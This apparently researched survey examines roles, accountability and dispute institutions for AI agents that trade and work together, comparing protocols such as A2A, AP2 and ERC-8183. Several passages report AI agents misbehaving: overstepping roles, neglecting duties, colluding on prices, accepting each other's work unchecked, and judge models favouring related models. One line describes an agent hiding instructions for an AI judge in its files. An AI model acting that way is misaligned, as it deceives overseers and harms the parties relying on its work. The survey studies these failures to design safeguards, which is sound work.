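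The Reviewer passes the first two tests because only its approval sent an answer to the evaluator, and the researchers could put a different model in its place. It does badly on the others because nobody could ask it to justify a refusal, and it could have approved an answer of its own, since the software submitted whichever final answer came last. The Planner's role was little more than a label. Its instructions forbade it to give a final answer, but the software did not enforce this.

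The Reviewer's title changed how the agent used its power to decide what to submit. In later attempts where its instructions allowed approval, the Reviewer still declined 75% of the time, while the third agent in the team without roles, which also had this power, declined 4%.

Titles can also misrepresent what agents may do. *AuthorityLens* (2026) measured the authority that agents actually have and found that Build and Plan, two configurations of the coding assistant OpenCode, had the same authority overall. Agents can pass their authority to other agents they create, so restricting one agent may not restrict the team. Anthropic found that adding a "CEO hierarchy" to the prompts of a game-development team made little difference. An agent with the title of manager fails the first test if it can't assign, reject or stop work.

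### Doing somebody else's job

In *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent "oversteps" when it does work described in another role's instructions, as when a code reviewer rewrites the code. The paper tests two systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which agents with titles such as CEO and programmer develop software together. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which at least one agent overstepped.

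| Remedy | ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B | MetaGPT with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions only | 43 | 25 |
| Examples of good and bad conduct in the prompt | 26 | 19 |
| A second model checks each reply and orders a new one | 15 | 15 |
| Further training on good conduct | 12 | 19 |
| Steering the model's internal activity | 8 | 8 |

The last remedy starts by measuring how a role instruction changes the model's internal activity on average, which gives a direction v for each role. A small detector estimates the probability p that the agent is overstepping. At each step of writing, the software changes the activity h to

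h + αpv,

where α sets the overall strength. The correction is therefore strongest when the agent seems to be leaving its role.

These are small models from 2024, and bigger versions of Qwen overstepped less. In ChatDev, tasks with overstepping scored 21% lower for quality and took 86% longer, but this may be because those tasks were harder. A company could also stop a reviewer from changing code by denying it access to the files, but the reviewer could still write a new version in its comments. Yang, Thakur and colleagues saw something similar when they gave the Planner a form with no space for a final answer. The Planner gave no final answer but often did the calculations anyway. Between 8% and 17% of these runs never finished, largely because agents kept filling in the form incorrectly.

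### Holding a senior role without doing the job

An agent can stay within its role and still neglect the role's duties. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put eight models in senior roles from three real institutions, over 12,392 runs. They wrote the junior participants' material in advance so that a senior agent that did its duty would tend to respond differently from one that chose the easier course. Some prompts gave only the title and the task, while others also listed the role's duties.

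| Senior role and duty | Test | What counted as failure | Title only | Duties listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference chair: weigh the reviewers' arguments | Three vague reviews oppose the paper's real outcome and one detailed review supports it | Siding with the vague majority | 48% | 28% |
| Judge: check lawyers' claims | One side misstates a fact that is in the court record | Repeating the error as fact | 3% | 3% |
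| Committee chair: report evidence with its limits | Two witnesses each attach two caveats to a claim | Citing a claim without either caveat | 47% | 33% |

The judges' result is good, although the models may have already known some of these US Supreme Court cases. Listing the duties increased how often the models pointed out the error, from 9% of rulings to 25%.

A chair could agree with the vague reviews because of its own reading of the paper, so the chairs' result needs a comparison. Models that saw only the paper went against its real outcome 31% of the time, so the reviews seem to account for about 17 of the 48 percentage points. With the duties listed, chairs showed no excess over the models that saw only the paper. But they also agreed less often with a majority that had good arguments, 91% of the time instead of 99%.

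Adding a second layer of management hardly helped. One agent recommended a decision, and a second agent with the same documents made the final decision. The second agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases. When it was instructed to overrule recommendations based only on counting votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939 cases.

Stronger models weren't reliably better. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models in general ability but last at doing its duty when given only a title. The committee results are useful mainly for comparing models, since three human judges' estimates of the failure rate ranged from 14% to 85%. Xie and colleagues also didn't test a version without a hierarchy, so the failures may have little to do with seniority.

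### Agents that claim rank

Experiments seem to disagree about whether rank influences agents. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), average conformity to a norm was between 80% and 88% whether agents were told that "a few people mentioned it casually" or that executives had ordered it. But rank had a large effect in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where five agents handled medical cases in turn and the third made a biased recommendation. When the prompts for the last two agents described the third agent's experience, the team was always wrong, even though the prompts warned that authorities can be mistaken, and it made no errors when the prompts left out that description.

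These results are compatible if models respond to any sign that a view has backing but are little affected by how much backing it has. The office-chat experiments on cancelled promises also fit this explanation, since gpt-6.1-sol usually dropped a promise when a colleague of equal rank told it to. Agents with important titles may also be harder to persuade. In *Belief in Authority* (2026), they kept their positions while the other agents shifted, even when the researchers controlled the content of the conversation.

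An electronic institution keeps its own record of who holds which role, so it doesn't have to rely on agents to detect false claims of rank. The record protects only the acts that the software checks. If T pretends to be a senior reviewer and talks S into approving a bad translation, the approval is valid because it comes from S.

### Answering, judgement and remedy

S should then have to explain the approval. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what agents would need in order to give and demand such explanations themselves. In their account, the process starts when someone notices a poor result. The responsible agent explains its actions to whoever is entitled to an explanation. That party questions the agent further, judges whether it acted properly and may order a remedy. The remedy can be to correct the result, pay compensation, punish the agent or make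 a change that prevents the failure from happening again.

Their example is a robot that brings supplies to an earthquake zone hours late. It tells the human operator that it made way for a rescue robot and then met an obstacle that wasn't on its map. The operator asks why it didn't request a new map. The robot replies that its rules allowed this only if the map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour, sends a drone with the supplies, and postpones maintenance so that other drones can update the maps more often. Some of those drones later break down, and the operator has to answer to a supervisor for not consulting a technician.

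An agent can answer in this way only if it has kept a record of what it knew, which options it considered and what happened. Such a record matters even more for language models, because their later explanations may not match how they reached a decision. If T has replaced S by the time a customer complains, T can answer for S's approval only by using the role's records.

It should also be clear what the agent agreed to do. Baldoni and colleagues, whose work Cranefield and Oren discuss, would make agents accountable only for goals they had explicitly accepted after learning what powers the role carried. An agent could say what resources it needed before accepting. If S said that one hour was enough to check 1,000 descriptions, and the marketplace gave it that hour, S would be accountable if it failed.

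This is a research programme, not a working system. Cranefield and Oren also warn that every inquiry may end with another rule, a problem familiar from university paperwork. For example, if one reviewer misses an error, the operators of a marketplace may be tempted to make all reviewers submit a report on every sentence.

### Nothing to lose

A human reviewer who approves bad work may lose her job and reputation. S has no career and may not care whether it remains a reviewer. One might therefore object that its role is only a label, since nothing bad can happen to S if it neglects its duties.

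This objection doesn't affect the role's powers. S's approval releases the payment whether or not S has anything at stake, just as the Reviewer's refusals kept its team from getting feedback. Some forms of accountability are also still possible. The marketplace can question S, correct the result, change its instructions or give the role to T, and the earthquake example shows that such changes can be useful even when the agent did nothing wrong. Cranefield and Oren cite a distinction between soft accountability, which requires answers, and hard accountability, which also requires sanctions and compensation. S can answer questions about its decisions, but the translation company would have to pay any compensation.

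The objection is more serious for duties that require judgement. A chair that only counts votes can reach the same decision, and explain it just as confidently, as one that weighs the arguments. A human chair might take more care because colleagues could find out if they didn't. But agents also took more care when their prompts listed the duties, even though they had no more to lose. The marketplace could go further and take a deposit from S's company, but it could keep the deposit only if it found out that S had approved translations without reading them.

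## What current agent-to-agent systems provide

The imaginary marketplace where S and B met can hold deposits, keep a ledger and replace a careless reviewer. In late 2026, companies that want their agents to deal with each other have to combine several systems instead. Some carry messages or payments, while others store ratings or contract terms.

### Tasks in the Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is a common format that agents from different makers use to find each other and hand over work. Google developed it, and the Linux Foundation now governs it. An agent using A2A sees the messages and files the other agent sends, the state of each task, and a "card" describing that agent. It can't see the other agent's model, memory or plans, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains.

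Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists everything that version 1 of the protocol can record about a task. If B asked S for the descriptions, the task would have an ID, a state, a history of messages and eventually the translated files, but no field for the creditor, the duty, the deadline or the remedy if S failed. The task states match the states of a commitment only loosely.

| State of the commitment | Nearest task state | How they differ |
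|---|---|---|
| Conditional: S has made an offer | None | The offer exists only as text in a message |
| Detached: B has accepted | Submitted or working | "Submitted" means that S's side has acknowledged a request, even if nobody has agreed a price |
| Satisfied: the descriptions have arrived | Completed | S's side reports this, and B doesn't have to agree |
| Violated: Friday has passed | None | A late task can still be "working" |
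| Cancelled by S | Rejected | S would use the same state to turn the job down on Monday |
| Released by B | Canceled | The state doesn't show whether B still has to pay |

The state "failed" means only that a task ended with an error, which does not necessarily violate a commitment. If S's software crashes on Tuesday, and S starts a new task and delivers on Thursday, the first task has failed but S has kept its commitment.

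"Rejected" is more troublesome because an agent can use it at any point, including after it has started work and decided that it can't or won't continue. If S drops B's job on Wednesday for the one that pays $300, the task ends in the same state as if S had declined on Monday. On one of its agent interfaces, the healthcare AI company Corti shows a rejection as "failed", and only a status message explains the difference.

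A task's "completed" status is final. If B discovers on Monday that fifty of the descriptions are in the wrong language, it has to open a new task that refers to the old one.

A2A identifies the debtor a little better. S's card can name the company behind S and carry a digital signature, although both are optional. The card also lists S's skills, but Google Cloud defines a skill as something "that the agent is likely to succeed at", which is a forecast rather than a commitment.

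A2A has no field for a creditor, but neither does email, and companies make binding contracts by email every day. S and B can likewise write their whole deal in prose in A2A messages, and a court could read it. But B's software has to detect on Saturday that S is late, and it would have to work that out from the prose. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) warns that all the tasks can succeed while the commercial commitment behind them has no support. For example, S could complete the task "send a quote" but quote a price that nobody had authorised.

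Developers can fill these gaps themselves. An agent can declare an extension to A2A and reject clients that don't follow it, so S's makers could require every order to name a debtor, a creditor and a deadline. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), A2A has four official example extensions, for purposes such as timestamps and tracing, and none covers governance. Unless other developers adopted the same extension, S could use it only with B.

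### What a payment mandate proves

A merchant that receives an order from an agent wants to know whether the agent's owner agreed to pay. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the owner's agreement in digitally signed permissions called *mandates*. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has one mandate for what the agent is buying and another for the payment.

If a person is present, she sees the final order and signs both mandates herself. If not, she signs "open" mandates beforehand that set limits. For example, a manager at the retailer might approve up to $250 for translations from three named suppliers. She signs them on a screen that no language model may control. The open mandates include B's public key, so only B can use them. B then finds a supplier and signs "closed" mandates for a particular order.

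| Document | Who signs it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The translation company | What it is selling, and at what price |
| Open mandates | The retailer's manager, or an approved provider of agents | The limits on what B may buy |
| Closed mandates | B | The order B chose within those limits |
| Receipts | The translation company and its payment processor | Whether they accepted the order and the payment |

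The merchant and the payment firms must check the mandates with ordinary code that gives the same result every time, because the designers treat the agent as a possible attacker. The check would stop B from spending $300, but it would not stop B from ordering Danish translations when the retailer needed Dutch, unless the manager had included the language among the limits.

B's signature connects the order to the manager's permission, so the retailer can't easily claim later that it never agreed to pay. The signature doesn't make B itself a debtor. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) cites a distinction between contracts that authorise an agent to act for one principal and contracts between parties that each answer for themselves. A mandate is mostly the first kind. The law of automated contracts determines whether the two companies also have a contract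 of sale, and the mandates would be very good evidence on that question.

AP2 does capture part of the sale itself. When a shop uses AP2 with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online checkouts, the shop first signs the terms of the order, and the buyer's side then signs a document containing that signature, so both have signed the same items and price. That makes it slightly unfair for the Legal Context Protocol's promoters, who back a rival kind of standard, to list "mutual agreement" among the things AP2 leaves out. AP2 doesn't prescribe what else a checkout contains, so the deadline "by Friday" is in the record only if the translation company put it there.

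The record also stops at the payment, so the mandates and receipts don't change if the descriptions never arrive. AP2 explains how to check that nobody has altered them when a dispute arises, but it doesn't cover the dispute itself. It also doesn't cover handing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so B couldn't yet pass its purchase on in a standard way.

### Mastercard's guarantee

On 10 June 2026, Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Pay for Machines, a service for agents that buy from each other continuously, sometimes for fractions of a cent. The product page, *Agent Pay for Machines*, gives the example of a coffee shop that wants a website. The shop's agent proposes a budget, the owner approves a spending limit, and a program on a blockchain records the authorisation. The agent then pays for photographs, text and hosting with digital vouchers. Sellers submit the vouchers in batches,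 and Mastercard guarantees payment.

In the translation sale, the guarantee would protect only S's side, in case B took the descriptions and didn't pay. Neither the announcement nor the product page describes what happens if B pays and receives nothing, which is the harder problem. This hardly matters for a payment of a tenth of a cent, since B can stop buying, but it matters more for a year of web hosting.

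Mastercard named more than 30 supporters at the launch but gave no figures for agents or transactions. It described the partnerships as a way to validate uses and establish common rules. In the same announcement, an executive at one partner, the payments company Adyen, said that payments between machines were "still in their early stages".

Agents that shop for consumers have got further. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, reports that Visa announced live purchases by agents across Europe in July, with more than 30 banks and merchants. Mastercard says that all the European banks issuing its cards can now support its older service, Agent Pay. Banks that can support it may not be using it, and in Denmark the first payment made entirely by an agent was still news. According to Birch, purchases through Meta's Muse agent average over $200, about the price of B's order, but these agents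 buy for people, and the figure doesn't show how many of the sellers were agents.

Mastercard lets only registered agents use Agent Pay. Birch points out that registration identifies the agent to the card network but doesn't give a merchant proof, valid outside that network, of who the agent's principal is and what that principal authorised. He adds that if the chain of authority begins with a shell company, the credential is properly signed but doesn't identify who is really behind the agent.

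### An escrow standard

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs. Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator. B, as the client, would create the job, name S as provider, and put $200 worth of digital tokens into escrow. S would submit a reference to its finished work. The evaluator would then mark the job complete, which pays S's side, or reject it, which refunds B. Every job has an expiry time, after which anyone can trigger a refund.

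This represents B's commitment to pay well, because B can't withdraw the money once the job is under way and the program pays S's side as soon as the evaluator approves. It barely represents S's commitment to deliver. B can name S as the provider and fund the job without S doing anything, so a funded job doesn't show that S ever agreed. If S ignores the job, B only gets its $200 back. An optional add-on requires suppliers to sign their bids, which would at least prove that S had offered to do the work at that price.

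Another problem is that the expiry time limits both S's work and the evaluator's decision. Suppose the job expires at midnight on Friday. If S delivers at 11 p.m. and the evaluator hasn't decided by midnight, anyone can send the money back to B, who may already have the descriptions. If the job expires a week later, the evaluator has time to read the descriptions, but the program will accept a delivery on Monday unless the evaluator rejects the job as late. Crapis and colleagues also allow the client to be its own evaluator, which brings back the risk that B takes the work and never approves it. S should insist on an independent evaluator and a late expiry, but would then depend on the evaluator to enforce Friday's deadline.

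Although the standard was still a draft in a copy from November 2026, *ERC-8183 Explained* (Noda, 2026) reports live versions on three blockchains within six weeks of the standard's publication. The article appeared on the blog of a company that sells blockchain services. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* describes a fourth version, where a job can require the client or evaluator to be a verified human. Neither article gives the number of completed or disputed jobs.

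Some marketplaces run escrow on their own servers instead. On dealwork.ai, a small site where people and agents post jobs, a contract begins when a worker claims a job. Nimbus, in *Every contract state change is signed and permanent*, says the site logs every later step, such as a request for review, a revision or a release of money from escrow. This is close to what S and B need, but the site keeps the log in its own database, so its operators decide how permanent the log is.

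### A registry full of placeholders

Before B puts money into escrow, it needs to know whether S does good work. ERC-8004, another Ethereum standard, lets anyone register an agent and lets the agent's customers post ratings. Unlike most of these systems, it has had an independent audit based on complete public records. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

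| Finding | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a working address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers that seem to be fake | 74% | 59% | 91% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating once the fakes are gone | 16% | 78% | 87% |

Only about 12,000 of the roughly 173,000 registrations led to anything B could contact. Many of the others were placeholders their owners had created in bulk. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which also found many registrations and little activity.

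The rules forbid an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can do so from a new address. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating a reputation at about 5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. Customers may attach proof of payment, but few ratings were linked to a verifiable transaction. An owner can also sell a registered identity, since it is a transferable token. Ratings attach to the token's number, so a new owner would presumably take over S's good record.

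The standard includes a third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work. These checks would be more useful to B than star ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found no live version of the registry on any of the three blockchains.

### Terms that a court could read

Even honest ratings wouldn't establish what S had agreed to do. On 24 June 2026, the American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol to record what agents agree to. Under the protocol, as described in the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, a seller publishes its terms where agents can find them. Before paying, the buyer's agent computes a fingerprint of the terms, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word, and compares it with the fingerprint the seller quoted. The payment record then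 includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps its own copy of the terms.

Suppose that on Saturday the translation company produces terms allowing two weeks for delivery. The retailer can compute the fingerprint of its own copy, which gives Friday as the deadline, and show that it matches the payment. If both companies lose the document, the fingerprint is useless, since nobody can reconstruct the terms from it. The fingerprint also can't show whether the descriptions arrived. The Association writes that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable", and only proves what the agreement was.

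Complying with the Legal Context Protocol takes much less than the launch text describes. In the version its makers posted in May, *The Standard* has one required field, the web address of the terms. The fingerprint, the buyer's acceptance and the method of settling disputes are all optional. A company could advertise support for the protocol after doing little more than putting a link in a file.

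A company that uses the optional fields can name the rules and place of arbitration. According to the Legal Context Protocol's account of Integra's software, awards under the Association's rules are enforceable in more than 170 countries. None of the other systems offers a comparable remedy, though the Association sells arbitration and so has an interest in recommending it. Arbitration would make no sense for a $200 dispute. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, an advisory section, accepts that settling disputes after the event is not worth the expense for large numbers of small sales. For these it suggests escrow, or software that compares what the seller promised with what it delivered.

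Google, IBM and the retailer Wayfair were among the founding contributors. Neither the launch text nor the standard gives the number of services that publish their terms this way or the number of arbitrations that have relied on a fingerprint.

### The agents that bought a logo

Two small companies, ClawBank and Shodai, announced that two of their AI agents, both incorporated, had negotiated, signed and carried out a Ricardian contract, according to the crypto news outlet Unchained. A Ricardian contract, an idea Ian Grigg introduced in 1996, is a legal document in ordinary prose tied to machine-readable data, so that a court can read the prose while a program carries out the steps. ClawBank sets up companies and bank accounts for agents, and Shodai turns agreements into programs that track each step.

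The agents arranged the purchase of a logo, with a single milestone. They agreed on scope, price, deadlines and how the buyer would accept the work. They signed the agreement through an ordinary electronic signature service and linked it to a program on Shodai's system. ClawBank's founder said the deal was not a scripted demonstration, and that he had told the agents only to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

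If the account is right, current agents can negotiate terms and complete the paperwork without a person choosing the deal. This is plausible, given the deals agents closed in Anthropic's office market. The signed document and the program attached to it are new. But the account comes from the companies themselves, and Unchained's report gives neither the price nor any outside confirmation.

The contract also doesn't show that the *agents* are bound, since the companies they acted through can owe the logo and the payment. Both agents seem to have been ClawBank's, so this was hardly a deal between strangers. A single logo purchase that goes well also tests very little. The contract would be more informative if the logo had arrived late or the buyer had refused it, and somebody had to decide which agent's company should pay.

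### One late delivery across all of them

Suppose S and B negotiated over A2A, the retailer's manager signed AP2 mandates, and B's $200 went into an ERC-8183 escrow that expires at midnight on Friday. The fingerprint of the terms, which include the $50 credit for lateness, is on record. Combining these systems would take some engineering, but nothing in their designs rules it out. Now suppose S misses the deadline.

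On Saturday morning, the A2A task is still "working". The mandates show that the retailer authorised the payment, which nobody disputes. B can recover the $200 from escrow, so it is no worse off in cash. The terms show that the translation company owes a $50 credit, but no program issues it, and no system has detected that S is late as the terms define lateness. Someone at the retailer has to read the terms and write to the translation company. In *PACT*, a proposal for a new standard, Sharma (2026) writes that existing specifications don't make one party financially answerable to another for a result it failed to deliver. The escrow refund is consistent with this, because it only returns B's own money.

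There don't seem to be reliable dispute figures for any of these systems, so it is hard to say how often agents' deals go wrong. The table shows what each system would contribute to a sale like this one.

| System | Identity | Stated duty | Record | Release | Adjudication | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent | Card, with optional signature | Only in message text | Messages and task states | Client can ask to cancel a task | None | None |
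| Agent Payments Protocol | Signing keys | Order signed by the merchant | Mandates and receipts | None | Evidence only | None |
| Agent Pay for Machines | Mastercard credential | Spending limit for the buyer | Vouchers | Not described | Not described | Guaranteed payment for sellers |
| ERC-8004 | Token that owners can sell | None | Ratings | None | Planned checks not live in May 2026 | Bad ratings |
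| ERC-8183 | Blockchain address | Job description | Job states and payments | Evaluator can reject the job | Evaluator | Refund of the buyer's money |
| Legal Context Protocol | Seller's web domain | Seller's published terms | Fingerprint, if used | Depends on the terms | Arbitration, if named | Arbitrator's award |
| ClawBank and Shodai | Companies behind the agents | Contract with one milestone | Signed document and linked program | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

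## The institutions agents would need

When S misses a deadline, someone at the retailer has to read the contract, because no part of the system has the job of deciding that S is late. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a society that had only primary rules, which are rules about how to behave. Its members would have no agreed way to find out what the rules were, change them, or decide whether somebody had broken one. A legal system deals with this by adding secondary rules, which are rules about the primary ones. A rule of recognition identifies the valid rules, rules of change let someone make or repeal them, and rules of adjudication give someone the power to settle disputes.

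On the translation marketplace, "late suppliers must send a notice" is a primary rule. Secondary rules might make the terms on the operator's website the valid ones, let the operator amend them with 30 days' notice, and give a panel the power to decide whether S was late.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* requires a society to have shared rules, which must likewise cover how to settle conflicts and what happens after a violation. The agents must also have their own objectives, decide for themselves, and interact in large numbers over time. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together don't qualify, because they only serve the team's goal. S and B don't qualify on their own either. Much of this is a matter of definition, and two companies can make a binding contract without any society of agents if a human court will hear their disputes. The argument works better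 as a warning about agents that trade every day and have nobody to settle their disagreements.

### Five proposals

The main proposals date from 2025 and 2026, and most are designs or lists of open problems. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) asks which of the legal institutions that support human markets would also be necessary for agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, proposes that agents trade in markets with controlled links to the human economy, so that a crash among agents doesn't spread to it. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes identities, courts and insurance that work across platforms.

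Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes that different agents make the rules, do the work and judge it. Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, and the design relies on a NetX digital token. The British research agency ARIA starts from cryptography and secure hardware. Its *Scaling Trust* (2026) aims to let agents make contracts with one another "without intermediaries".

| Proposal | Record | Judge | Sanction | Rule-making |
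|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Koh | Register of agents and their past conduct | Courts or a digital equivalent | Seizure of assets | Public or private regulators |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Tamper-proof ledgers | Software first, human experts for hard cases | Frozen accounts, revoked credentials | Legislators, after small trials |
| Chaffer and colleagues | Ledgers tied to an identity nobody can sell | Automated checks and jurors | Lost deposits, exclusion | Participants, by challenge and vote |
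| Ruan | Log that nobody can edit | Separate branch of agents, with a higher body above it | Lost deposits, suspended payments | Separate branch of agents |
| ARIA | Cryptographic proofs | No intermediary | Limits built into the protocol | The parties themselves |

### A shared record

Suppose B pays the $200 in advance, and the terms require 1,000 descriptions "ready to publish" by midnight on Friday. S's log shows that it sent the files at 11:40 p.m., but B's log shows that they arrived at 12:20 a.m. In 200 of the descriptions, S left the measurements in inches, which the retailer's French customers don't use. B claims the $50 credit for lateness and another $60 for converting the measurements.

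If S had delivered through the marketplace's server, both sides could rely on one clock. They would still need a rule about which event counts as delivery, since files can leave S before midnight and reach B after it. A tamper-proof ledger can record both times, but it doesn't determine which one counts. If the terms define delivery as arrival at the server, which was at 11:41, S is on time and only the measurements remain in dispute.

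The marketplace also has to decide how long to keep its records. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke one contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist forever. Permanent records help later customers avoid a cheat, but they can also send most of the business to a few suppliers with long histories, and in some economic models people do better when old records disappear. However, in a model by the economist Pei where players can manipulate their own records, cooperation always breaks down if the players are long-lived, though it can sometimes survive if they live for a medium length of time. A marketplace could therefore let old violations expire, but it shouldn't let suppliers delete them.

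### What "ready to publish" means

One way to deal with vague terms is to ban them. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents earn money only from tasks whose conditions a machine can check, a limit it calls deliberately restrictive. The condition "All measurements in centimetres" would meet this requirement. But S and B would have had to think of specifying centimetres on Monday, and doing so would have prevented their dispute even without the ban.

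Chaffer and colleagues would rather have people interpret such terms, and their model is Kleros, an online court that picks its jurors at random. In an early test, users submitted pictures to a list of dogs, and the organisation that built Kleros offered a reward to anyone who could get a clear picture of a cat onto the list. One user succeeded with a photograph of a white cat in snow. The organisation refused to pay, arguing that the picture wasn't clear enough, and the jurors agreed, although Chaffer and colleagues write that it unambiguously showed a cat. They think the case shows how a standard gains legitimacy when people can challenge and debate it. The case is less reassuring than they suggest, because the organisation that won it had also built the court.

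Disputes may arise more from uncertainty about the facts than from vague wording. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) examined contested bets on the prediction market Polymarket, where holders of a digital token vote on the outcome. The clarity of the rules did not predict which bets people would dispute. Disputes arose from conflicting reports, late confirmation and evidence that kept changing. Bets on public events differ from translations, but the result suggests that S and B might gain more from a better record of what happened than from more careful drafting.

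### Models as judges

In the Polymarket study, models with access to public information closely matched the token holders' final rulings. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a model the same cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges did, but so did a group of students, and few people would want them as judges. For a $60 dispute, both companies would probably welcome a judge that applies the rules predictably, though they might be less happy if it ruled that inches are acceptable because the contract never mentioned them.

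Models also tend to favour one side. *CyberJurors* (2026) compared models' verdicts with recorded votes in e-commerce disputes and found that the models predicted too many wins for the buyer. In cases decided by a single vote, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy differed by 66.5 percentage points between those the buyer won and those the seller won. A simulated jury that could consult earlier verdicts had a much smaller gap and was right in 73% of cases, compared with 67% for the best rival simulation. In *DRAssist* (2025), which covered domain name disputes, every model leaned towards the complainant. B is both the buyer and the complainant, so S would start at a disadvantage.

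S could try to overcome this by hiding instructions to the judge in its files. Chaffer and colleagues quote Tomašev and others, who warn that AI judges need protection against such manipulation and should come from independent bodies.

The American Arbitration Association already uses an AI model in real cases. According to AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), its AI Arbitrator started with two-party construction disputes that can be settled from documents alone. Both parties must opt in, and a human arbitrator reviews the decision that the model drafts. According to the Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the service now also takes commercial cases. Under the *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), only the Association may interpret the rules, and either the Association or the human arbitrator decides matters they don't cover. These are rules of adjudication in Hart's sense, and they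 leave the final decision to people.

Human review of every $60 dispute would probably cost more than the disputes are worth. Tomašev and colleagues propose that software monitor the market and flag problems, a second automated system hold the money and collect evidence, and human experts hear only complex, novel or high-stakes cases. B's claim would probably never reach a person. The marketplace could at least have people recheck a random sample of small rulings, which would reveal a bias towards buyers.

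### A judge built on the same model as the parties

S, B and the judge may all run on the same model, or on models from one developer. If only S shares the judge's model, B may fear favouritism. The evidence for it is mixed:

- *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 was too lenient with Claude's failures and GPT-6 Sol with GPT-4o's. But GPT-5 mini, which also comes from OpenAI, was biased against GPT-4o.
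- In *AgentAbstain* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave GPT-5.5 a score of 52.6%. Judges from two other developers gave it 51.2% and 55.2%.
- *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared a judge from the same developer as the agent's model with a panel from three other developers. In 48 of 192 comparisons, only the panel preferred the agent's answer. In four, only the related judge did.

These tests check whether a judge favours agents running on models related to its own over agents running on unrelated ones. If S and B both share the judge's model, neither gains from favouritism, but all three may miss the same errors. A model that missed the inches when translating may also miss them when judging, and comparing scores across developers wouldn't necessarily reveal this.

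A panel of judges from different developers should help with both problems, but it needs a rule for ties. The four judges in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* split two to two on 27% of conversations. When the researchers counted ties as failures, the panel misjudged the difference between two agents by 2.7 percentage points on airline tasks and 0.5 on retail tasks. When they counted ties as successes, it overstated the retail difference by 8.3 points. For S and B, the rule for ties determines who has the burden of proof. If a tie means the claim fails, B has to persuade three of the four judges.

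The parties are poor judges of each other's work. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that pairs of agents can settle into accepting that work without checking it, even after a model from another developer replaces one of them.

### Making somebody pay

Suppose the panel awards B the $60. S has no money, and suspending its account does little to the translation company if the company can open another. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make sure there are assets to collect from: registering every agent under a person or company that answers for all its actions, or letting agents own assets that a court can seize, as an A-corp would. They object to the first that few areas of law make people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. That objection is serious when an agent injures a stranger, but weaker here because the company offered the translations for sale and the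 retailer only wants what it paid for.

If several agents worked on the order, B may not know which of them left the inches in. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated team as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation. B could then claim against the team without tracing the mistake.

An insurer could also pay. Chaffer and colleagues discuss a proposal by Hu and Chen under which specialised insurers put up deposits for many agents, charge them premiums, and inspect them privately. The translation company wouldn't have to tie up its own money for every order, and the insurer would have a reason to check S's work. But large insurers have been reducing their cover for such risks. WR Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion of AI claims for several kinds of liability policy, though newer firms offer cover of up to $50 million. Chaffer and colleagues also warn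 that the market for cyberattack insurance grew large without making companies much more secure, because insurers couldn't assess each customer's risk in enough detail.

Some evidence suggests that sanctions change what agents do. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI-run firms decide repeatedly how much of several goods to produce. Such firms can raise prices by dividing the goods between them. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. Adding a written ban to the prompt did not reliably help. When software checked the market's results for signs of collusion and applied sanctions from a published list, the rate fell to 5.6%. The software could impose only the listed penalties, a protection S would want too. The researchers were testing their own framework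 in one kind of market, but the gap between the ban and the sanctions is large.

Leaving punishment to the traders looks less promising. In the public goods game of *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), letting players pay to punish one another raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of a possible 20, but lowered AI agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. As *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) points out, punishing also costs the punisher, so each player would rather leave it to someone else. A marketplace can instead pay for enforcement with fees it collects from everyone.

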